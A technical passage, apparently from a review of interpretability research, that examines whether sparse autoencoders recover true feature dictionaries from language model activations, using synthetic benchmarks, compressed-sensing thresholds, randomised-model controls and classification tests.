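The smallest setting happens to lie almost on the curve, since ℓ1 minimisation would need about 250 dimensions. The MCC of BatchTopK, Matryoshka and JumpReLU SAEs falls steeply as n approaches this value, but the fall begins at much larger n. This fits the kind of estimate given earlier for a one-pass readout better. At about 500 dimensions, even a readout with the true atoms would miss half of the active features, and the three SAEs lose accuracy at around 500 dimensions or slightly fewer.

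Neither estimate explains the results in higher dimensions. The SAEs never exceed 0.76, even when ρ is a tenth of the threshold. BatchTopK and Matryoshka also get worse as the dimension rises from 768 to 1,536, although the recovery problem gets easier.

Vafaii and colleagues tested how much BeFOND depends on competition between overlapping atoms. At 256 dimensions, its MCC was 0.69 when atoms could suppress one another and 0.28 when they could not interact. Random atoms would score about 0.25, so BeFOND learned almost nothing without the competition. Here, better inference during training led to a better dictionary.

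BeFOND may have an advantage on this benchmark. Its on-or-off codes suit features whose magnitudes barely vary, and Vafaii and colleagues switched off the rule that makes a child feature's magnitude depend on its parent's. BeFOND's lead might be smaller if magnitudes varied more.

### How matching pursuit exploits overlap

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ran a similar sweep with an L0 of 25. With fewer dimensions, matching pursuit explained more of the variance even as its MCC and F1 fell, while the other SAEs explained less. They conclude that matching pursuit uses chance overlaps between directions to improve its reconstructions.

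Even if the unexplained part of an activation is unrelated to every atom, one of 4,096 atoms will match it fairly well by chance. A step that uses such a match removes about 5% of the unexplained part's squared length in 256 dimensions, but only about 0.9% in 1,536. The version of the algorithm in this experiment always takes the full number of steps, so after it has found all the features it has atoms for, the remaining steps add chance matches. Training then updates the atoms using codes that include these matches.

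Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this may explain why the simple SAE encoder is so hard to beat. Results from Vafaii and colleagues make that conclusion look too strong. The MCC of matching pursuit fell only from 0.71 to 0.68 across their range, and at 256 dimensions it was well above that of every SAE with an encoder. Matching pursuit's good reconstructions are still poor evidence that it has found the true features, but it does not seem to be worse at finding them when features overlap heavily.

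### One atom for every feature

Vafaii and colleagues also trained dictionaries with 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, so that every feature could have its own atom. The first version of each SAE used a standard training recipe. Three SAEs also had a second version, with a retuned L0 and changes meant to keep atoms active, such as replacing inactive atoms with directions taken from the reconstruction error. The F1 scores are averages over features, and an atom counts as unused if it was never active in a million test samples.

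| Method | MCC | F1 | F1, rarest quarter | Unused atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1,672 |
| BatchTopK, modified | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 504 |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.19 | 8,092 |
| JumpReLU, modified | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 367 |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 5,159 |
| Matryoshka, modified | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 495 |
| ReLU with ℓ1 penalty | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 149 |
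| Matching pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 2 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0 |

With standard training, about half of the JumpReLU SAE's atoms were never active, and its MCC was 0.48. The modified version reached 0.86 with the same δ, ρ and data, so no threshold that depends only on sparsity and dimension could predict both results. Results for the modified versions come from single runs, and the rest are averages over three.

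Matching pursuit no longer has the worst recovery when it has enough atoms. Its MCC rises from 0.71 with 4,096 atoms to 0.81 with 16,384, although the larger dictionary also has to match the rare features. This supports the idea that its poor scores in the standard benchmark come partly from having too few atoms.

### The tests on one curve

The next table combines these tests with two of the earlier experiments. The thresholds are for nonnegative codes and random directions, and come from the formula for known dictionaries rather than from the papers. Each ρ uses the average number of active features.

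| Test | δ | ρ | Threshold | Magnitudes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues, equal rates | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.164 | Log-normal, mostly 0.8 to 1.3 | TopK found 99.9% of features, the other SAEs almost none |
| The same, uneven rates | 0.031 | 0.20 | 0.164 | As above | TopK found 43%, the others 7–9% |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, standard benchmark | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.185 | Average 4 to 5, small spread | Best F1 0.88 |
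| Vafaii and colleagues, 256 dimensions | 0.016 | 0.133 | 0.137 | Average 4 to 5, small spread | SAEs' MCC 0.49 to 0.68 |
| The same, 1,536 dimensions | 0.094 | 0.022 | 0.235 | As above | SAEs' MCC 0.60 to 0.74 |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues, 100 features in 47 dimensions | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.53 | Uniform, 0 to 1 | DL-FISTA's MCC 0.98, ReLU and TopK SAEs' 0.35 to 0.45 |
| *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, no nesting | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.37 | Between 1 and 2 | No SAE recovered the dictionary |

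A benchmark's position relative to the threshold curve does little to predict how well SAEs recover its features. The 1,536-dimension test should be the easiest, since its ρ is 9% of the threshold, but no SAE had an MCC above 0.74 on it. The only nearly complete dictionary in the table came from the equal-rates test, which should be the hardest because its ρ is 122% of the threshold.

The failures below the curve are stronger evidence than the success above it, because they come from several groups, generators and kinds of SAE, while the success comes from one kind of SAE on one data set. The failures show that a recoverable code is not enough for an SAE to learn the dictionary. The success shows that a recoverable code isn't necessary either, at least if the learned directions only need a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the true ones.

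The benchmarks measure outcomes differently. Only the MCC used by Barin-Pacela and colleagues compares codes, and Korznikov and colleagues let one atom match several features. Similarly, Shi and colleagues note that seemingly conflicting recovery guarantees often assume different decoders, distributions or permitted errors. But no choice of score would reverse the results in the two extreme rows.

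### Wrong settings for M and L0

The curve assumes a complete dictionary, but the standard SynthSAEBench SAE has only one atom for every four features. Such an SAE can lower its loss by mixing features, as in the earlier example with two features and one atom. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this hedging and consider it part of the problem to solve, because they expect SAEs trained on real models to have too few atoms as well.

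A narrow dictionary also makes the right L0 unclear. On average 34 features are active, but an SAE with too few atoms cannot represent all of them, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that an L0 of 25 worked well for most SAEs. As they raised L0 from 15 to 45, recall rose and precision fell, so changing L0 could not improve both. At the lowest values, many atoms in the Matryoshka SAEs were almost never active.

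Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAEs on the same benchmark with L0 set to 20 and to 100. They scored each SAE by the average best cosine similarity between true and learned features.

| SAE | L0 = 20 | L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 |

Every SAE did better with about three times the true number of active features than with too few. But in the diffuse-phase experiments, where the codes had at least twelve times the true number of active units, the atoms were mostly wrong.

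The ranking of the SAEs is harder to explain, because Matryoshka came last here but first in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's results on the same benchmark. The scores are not identical, but the difference in ranking probably comes mostly from training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an extra loss designed for Matryoshka SAEs to revive unused atoms, and they tuned the JumpReLU settings for synthetic data. Rankings of SAE designs on synthetic data should therefore be treated with caution.

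### Correlated, nested and rare features

Random correlations had only small effects on SynthSAEBench. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, most SAEs explained more of the variance, while F1 fell slightly and MCC showed no clear trend. This would fit with SAEs using fewer active units by mixing correlated features in one atom. Changing the number of independent correlation patterns from 1 to 100 made almost no difference. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that overlap and hierarchy hide most of the effect of correlation.

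They also tried deeper trees, with two children per feature and up to six levels below the root. The ranking of the SAEs stayed about the same. Both versions include trees, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortfall the trees cause.

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) isolated the effect of hierarchy in a much smaller experiment. An SAE with four atoms was trained on four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, each with magnitude 1. There is no superposition, so projecting onto the true atoms recovers every code exactly, however many features are active. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5%. When the four features were active independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

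The experimenters then let the second feature be active only when the first was, without changing how often the second was active. With ordinary training, the SAE now learned the merged solution that the theory of nested features predicts, though it still learned the two independent features perfectly.

In the diffuse-phase experiments, by contrast, no SAE merged nested features. The paper concludes that trained SAEs may not reach the minimum of the ideal sparse-coding objective. The small experiment suggests that they can reach it when the directions don't overlap, so overlap may have kept the larger SAEs from reaching it.

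Rare features can be slow to learn even with plenty of data. In SynthSAEBench, a feature that is active on one input in 2,000 still appears about 100,000 times among the 200 million training samples, but it contributes to few updates. Vafaii and colleagues prove that, with the codes held fixed, ordinary gradient descent takes longer in its slowest direction than in its fastest by a factor of at least the ratio of the highest firing rate to the lowest. That ratio is 800 for the rates specified in this benchmark. In a simplified analysis near the correct dictionary, Adam, the optimiser that most SAEs use, reduces the bound to the square root of the ratio, or about 28.

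BeFOND rescales its updates to remove this dependence, though the rescaling is exact only under special conditions. With one atom per feature, it reached an F1 of 0.95 on the rarest quarter of features. The modified Matryoshka SAE reached 0.85 on them without this correction, so other changes to training can largely overcome slow learning.

### Have any experiments varied magnitudes alone?

Testing whether SAEs are as insensitive to magnitudes as exact ℓ1 minimisation would require changing only the magnitudes. The tests in the placement table also differ in dimension, sparsity, training and scoring, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of magnitude.

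Chanin and Garriga-Alonso come closest. They gave all features the same standard deviation of magnitude and raised it from 0.5 to 10, keeping average magnitudes between 4 and 5 and all SAEs at an L0 of 25. The larger spread improved every SAE's MCC but lowered its F1 score. At the high end of the range, the plain ReLU SAE with an ℓ1 penalty had the best MCC, and they could not explain why.

Their explanation for the general pattern is plausible. Strong activations make a feature's direction stand out, while weak ones are hard to tell apart from interference. The claim about strong activations fits the earlier calculation with fourth powers, where each atom appears as a peak. For an active feature, the average fourth power of the magnitude, divided by the square of the average second power, is about 2.6 at the largest spread and close to 1 at the smallest, so the peaks become more prominent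 as the spread grows. The claim about weak activations fits the prediction that a one-pass encoder loses weak features first.

But the experiment also changes sparsity. The generator draws each magnitude from a normal distribution and sets negative values to zero. With a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 10, this removes about a third of the activations. When a parent is removed, so are all its descendants. The average number of active features must therefore fall well below 34, while the SAEs still use an L0 of 25.

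The F1 score has a related problem. By the paper's definition, a feature counts as active if the generator selected it, even if its magnitude came out as zero. No method can detect those cases. If the code follows this definition, a perfect detector at the largest spread would have a recall of about 0.67 and an F1 of about 0.80, so part of the measured drop would occur with any SAE.

A cleaner test would use only positive magnitudes, keep their average square fixed, and change only the shape of their distribution. Running ℓ1 minimisation with the true dictionary on the same data would check that the known-dictionary threshold stays the same, as expected. For SAEs, the theory gives no firm prediction, because a wider spread of magnitudes makes directions easier to learn but weak features easier to miss.

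## What can be checked in real language models

The designers of synthetic tests choose n, m and k, so they know where each test falls relative to the threshold curve. In a language model we know only n, the number of dimensions in a layer. Researchers have therefore assumed values for m and k, or run tests that do not need them.

### Why a model has no fixed place on the curve

We cannot infer m, the number of features, from an SAE's size. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million atoms, of which about 12 million were ever active. Neither number is a count of features, because several atoms can share one feature, one atom can mix several features, and a rare feature may have no atom. "Gemma Scope", the paper introducing a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, warns that 30 million atoms would not establish the existence of 30 million features.

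We can't learn k from L0 either, because the researcher sets L0, directly in a TopK SAE and through the penalty in other SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 atoms on a layer of Gemma-2-2B at L0 values of 80, 115, 160, 225 and 320. Suppose we took these settings as estimates of k. The table gives the threshold for nonnegative codes in the layer's 2,304 dimensions under three guesses about m.

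| Assumed number of features | Active features at the threshold | L0 settings below it |
|---|---|---|
| 73,728 | about 380 | all five |
| 1 million | about 210 | 80, 115, 160 |
| 1 billion | about 97 | 80 |

The same layer can therefore be on either side of the threshold, depending on two numbers that nobody has measured. A study by the SynthSAEBench team, cited by Shi and colleagues, hints that k is larger than the usual settings. It concludes that many commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

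The magnitudes are just as uncertain. An ℓ1 penalty shrinks an SAE's outputs, and a one-pass encoder tends to miss weak features, so the outputs are a biased sample of the true values. We would not need the magnitudes for exact ℓ1 minimisation, but in practice k depends on them, because we have to decide whether hundreds of barely active features count as active or as noise.

### A million features with 100 active

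Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimated that a million features with 100 active need about 920 dimensions for sparse recovery and about 20,000 for a linear readout. The first figure uses the rule of thumb with C = 1, but their synthetic sweep put the transition near C = 2.

On the Donoho–Tanner curve, the best threshold for nonnegative codes is z = 3.06, where g(z) is 0.000162. The active features then contribute 100 × 10.36 = 1,036 dimensions and the inactive ones 999,900 × 0.000162 = 162, for a total of about 1,200. For signed codes, the best threshold is z = 3.24 and the total is about 1,310. A typical layer's 4,096 dimensions would be more than enough in both cases.

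That conclusion depends much more on the assumed k than on the assumed m. The next table gives the number of dimensions that ℓ1 minimisation needs with nonnegative codes and random directions.

| Active features | 100,000 features | 1 million features | 1 billion features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 840 | 1,200 | 2,380 |
| 300 | 2,050 | 3,070 | 6,550 |
| 1,000 | 5,220 | 8,420 | 19,700 |

With 100 active features, multiplying the total number of features by 10,000 less than triples the number of dimensions required. With a million features in total, raising the number of active features from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the required dimensions by seven. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and a million features reaches the threshold at about 420 active features if the codes are nonnegative and 370 if they are signed. By this calculation, recovery in such a layer is possible with 100 active features,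 which is a plausible number, but not with 500.

### A billion features in Gemma-2-2B

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that features overlap about as much in SynthSAEBench as a billion features would in Gemma-2-2B. They measure overlap as each feature's largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature, averaged over all features. This average is about 0.15 for SynthSAEBench.

The figure of a billion is an assumption that they consider reasonable. They could not have estimated it from overlap, because even a precise measurement would leave the number of directions uncertain by orders of magnitude. For m random directions in n dimensions, the overlap measure is close to √(2 ln m / n), which barely changes as m grows. By my calculation, a billion random directions in 2,304 dimensions give an overlap of about 0.13, and it would take about a trillion to reach 0.15.

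### Classifying text from the codes

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested DL-FISTA, the dictionary learner that solves for each code separately, on real activations from eight text-classification datasets. The tasks included identifying a person's profession from a biography and identifying the language of a text. For each method, they trained a logistic classifier on the codes and measured its accuracy on new text. They compared the results with a linear probe, which is the same kind of classifier trained on the raw activations. The dictionaries had 2,048 atoms for Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 512 dimensions, and 16,384 atoms for Gemma-2-2B.

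| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21% | 95.62% |
| SAE codes | 92.21% | 94.63% |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38% | 95.79% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the TopK SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the SAE is far larger than the variation between training runs. Its average lead over the linear probe is only 0.17 points on each model, which on Pythia is about the size of the reported uncertainty.

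These results show that per-sample inference is practical with 16,384 atoms, and that its codes preserve slightly more of the information these tasks need. They provide little evidence about whether the atoms are true features. The raw activations do almost as well even though they contain no separated features, so a wrong dictionary that preserved the same information could also score highly.

A better test would withhold some combinations of concepts from training, as the synthetic experiments did. A classifier that relied on a neighbouring concept instead of the right feature would then fail on those combinations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues note that no public benchmark does this with known concepts in natural text, so the failure they found in SAEs on synthetic data remains untested on real language.

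### SAEs with random parts

Without ground truth, we can at least test whether a score falls when we limit what an SAE can learn. Korznikov and colleagues trained three restricted versions of each SAE on 500 million tokens. One kept its atoms fixed at random directions, and another kept its encoder weights fixed. The third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its atoms, but each atom had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

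They measured explained variance and scores for interpretability, probing and editing. The interpretability score is the automated kind described earlier. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses only the most relevant atom, where chance is 0.5. The editing score measures whether changing the code can alter one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

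| Score on Gemma-2-2B | Fully trained | Soft-frozen atoms | Frozen atoms | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU, L0 = 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Interpretability (BatchTopK, L0 = 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | – |
| Single-atom probing (BatchTopK, L0 = 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at L0 = 160 |

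The near-equal scores for interpretability and editing come from the soft-frozen SAE, which can still learn a great deal about the true directions. If its starting directions are uniformly random, the nearest of the 73,728 has a cosine of only about 0.09 with a typical true feature. Moving that direction towards the feature as far as the constraint allows raises the cosine to 0.8 × 0.09 + 0.6 × 0.996, or about 0.67.

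But 0.67 is below the 0.8 cut-off that Korznikov and colleagues used to count a feature as recovered in their synthetic test. So an SAE can score about as well as a fully trained one while recovering almost no features by that standard. High scores on these tests are therefore not evidence that a fully trained SAE has recovered more.

Learning does matter, since the fully frozen versions lose about 30% of the explained variance and do worse at editing. Shi and colleagues point to other tests where the difference is clearer. When the classifier could use five atoms instead of one, the handicapped SAEs fell behind by 3% to 8% of the trained score. In a task where GPT-2 has to work out which of two people received an object, an SAE with frozen atoms gave much worse control over the answer than trained ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the scores, not a verdict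 on SAEs.

### SAEs on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with random numbers of the same mean and variance, then trained TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. For each SAE they scored descriptions of 100 atoms. The scores were similar for trained and randomised models, and both were far above those for a control in which every word received fresh random noise as its input vector.

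A random network could produce interpretable atoms by passing on sparse structure that is already in its input. Text is sparse because each position contains one word (or part of one) out of tens of thousands. If a layer multiplies its input y = Φx by a matrix W, the output is (WΦ)x, which has a new dictionary, WΦ, but the same sparse codes. Heap and colleagues give a small example in which a nonlinear network also roughly preserves this structure. They consider whether random networks might create sparse structure of their own as well, and leave open which explanation matters more.

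If the first explanation is right, an SAE on a random network may be recovering true features in the sense of the linear model. But they would be features of the text, and we could not use them to learn anything about what the network learned. Heap and colleagues found some support for this when they measured how many different tokens activate each atom. In trained models, the atoms responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, while in randomised models they continued to respond to one or a few.

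Models trained on board games allow a sharper comparison because the state of the board is known. Shi and colleagues report a test on a network trained on chess moves. The best SAEs scored 0.48 for having atoms that detect individual board properties, compared with 0.11 for SAEs on a randomised network. For reconstructing the board from reliable atoms, the scores were 0.85 and 0.01. Linear probes on the trained network reached 0.98 on both measures, so the SAEs had clearly learned something about the network but had missed much of what its activations contained.

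### Agreement between training runs

If two SAEs recover the true dictionary, their atoms must match, and we can check this on any model. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison of two SAEs with 3,072 atoms, trained from different random starts. In one SAE, 94% of the atoms had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Another study found that the atoms that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns.

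Agreement between training runs is necessary for recovery but not sufficient. In the example of three directions in the plane with two features always active, every successful run would find the same wrong dictionary. In a separate test on GPT-2, a small SAE trained on the 49,152 atoms of a larger one explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own atoms for each. The larger SAE's atoms may therefore be combinations of simpler parts, and two large SAEs could learn the same combinations.

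### What SAEs leave unexplained

So far I have assumed that the linear model is right and only its parameters are unknown. The activations that SAEs fail to reconstruct, which researchers call dark matter, give some reason to doubt that assumption.

If activations were purely sparse sums, a large enough dictionary with good inference should bring the error close to zero. Shi and colleagues cite measurements by Engels and colleagues on Gemma 2 9B, where the unexplained share of the variance followed

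0.186 + 2.708 × M^(−0.317)

This formula gives 31% with 16,384 atoms and 22% with a million. Its lower limit is 18.6%, although that is an extrapolation beyond the measured sizes.

The error is also partly predictable. A linear function of the activation predicted the error vector with an R² of 0.15 to 0.72, depending on the SAE, and the error's squared length with an R² of 0.70 to 0.95. Larger SAEs tended to fail on the same pieces of text as smaller ones.

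The error can be predictable from y even if y = Φx holds. If the dictionary lacks one atom φ that is orthogonal to all the others, the error is the projection of y onto φ, which is a linear function of y. Shrinkage also makes the error predictable. An SAE that returns 90% of every activation leaves an error of 0.1y. In the measurements, the predictable part became smaller as the dictionary grew, as we would expect if it came from missing features.

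The part that stays roughly constant could come from the one-pass encoder, or from a dense component of the activations that no sparse code describes. A study of SAEs on GPT-2 favours the second explanation. As dictionary size increased, the SAEs' error fell much faster than the error on random Gaussian data, which has no sparse structure, but it seemed to be approaching a limit above zero. A Gaussian-like component in the activations would produce such a limit.

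A dense component could make codes unrecoverable in practice well before the number of active features, k, reaches the noiseless limit. Suppose the component makes up 18.6% of the variance in Gemma 2 9B's 3,584 dimensions and behaves like independent noise. With a million features, 100 of them active with signed values, the noise formula from the threshold section limits the error of the penalised ℓ1 method to about 13% of the code's squared length. With 300 active, the noiseless threshold is 3,400 dimensions, so recovery would still be possible in principle. But the error bound rises to more than four times the code's squared length, which is larger than the error from returning all zeros.

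### Features that curve

Some concepts do not fit a single direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) collected activations from Llama-3.1-8B on sentences that differed only in a day, an age, a temperature or a colour. The days formed a loop and the colours a curved surface, with similar values next to each other. Gradually moving an activation from one value's average to the next value's, such as from Wednesday's to Thursday's, changed the model's output probabilities smoothly, so the model seems to use these shapes.

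Two perpendicular directions with signed codes reproduce every point on a circle, so a circle is consistent with the equation y = Φx. But the atoms are not unique, since any rotation of the two directions works equally well. A sparsity penalty also favours a larger dictionary. The absolute values in the code for a point on a unit circle sum to 1.27 on average with two directions, but never to more than 1.04 with twelve directions spaced evenly around the circle.

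The values of m and k are then unclear. The circle of months could count as two features or twelve, and a continuous quantity such as temperature has no natural number of directions. The threshold curve also stops applying, because the directions for neighbouring months have a cosine of 0.87, much higher than in the random arrangement the curve assumes.

Bhalla and colleagues propose a different target, a small fixed group of atoms that spans the whole shape. They prove that an idealised sparse decoder achieves this if the reconstruction is good, some group of atoms spans exactly the right subspace, and every two atoms have an inner product below 1/(2k − 1), where k is the dimension of that subspace. For a circle, where k = 2, the limit is 1/3. They found that SAEs on Llama mixed the two solutions. Many atoms responded to limited ranges of values and often duplicated one another, so the SAEs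 used far more atoms than the shape had dimensions.

The evidence for curved features is open to dispute. Shi and colleagues describe a toy network that produced a similar circle by compressing twelve ordinary features that tended to occur together. If language models do the same, y = Φx could hold with one direction per month, but the directions would depend on which features co-occur, so the proofs behind the threshold curve would still not apply.

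Bhalla and colleagues think SAEs can still be useful despite the mismatch. If an SAE reconstructs activations well, its codes must preserve the shape, and the remaining problem is finding which atoms belong together. They grouped atoms by how often the atoms were active together or excluded one another. According to Shi and colleagues, this separated the colours, days and temperatures in Llama, but grouping atoms by the similarity of their directions did not.

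### Detection and intervention

Researchers who use SAEs can also reply that they do not need the true dictionary. Shi and colleagues describe several successes. In Claude 3 Sonnet, an SAE found atoms that respond to security flaws in code and to deception, and forcing selected atoms to be active changed the model's output as expected. In Pythia-70M, about 100 SAE units accounted for most of the model's behaviour on subject–verb agreement, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half.

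Both results have qualifications. The researchers chose the Claude examples because they worked and tuned the strength of the interventions by hand. The Pythia analysis kept the SAE's reconstruction error as a separate input, and removing the error from the main activations severely disrupted the model.

When a concept is known in advance, simpler methods usually detect it better than SAEs do. In a comparison on 500 concepts in two Gemma models, directions fitted to labelled examples detected concepts better than SAE atoms did. In another study, SAE-based classifiers were worse on average than logistic regression, even with scarce data or unreliable labels. Unlike these methods, an SAE can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for, but neither study measured that.

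A wrong atom can still be a good detector. In the earlier example with "animal" and "dog", the joint atom worked well for finding dogs, but adding it to an activation to insert "dog" would strengthen "animal" by the same amount.
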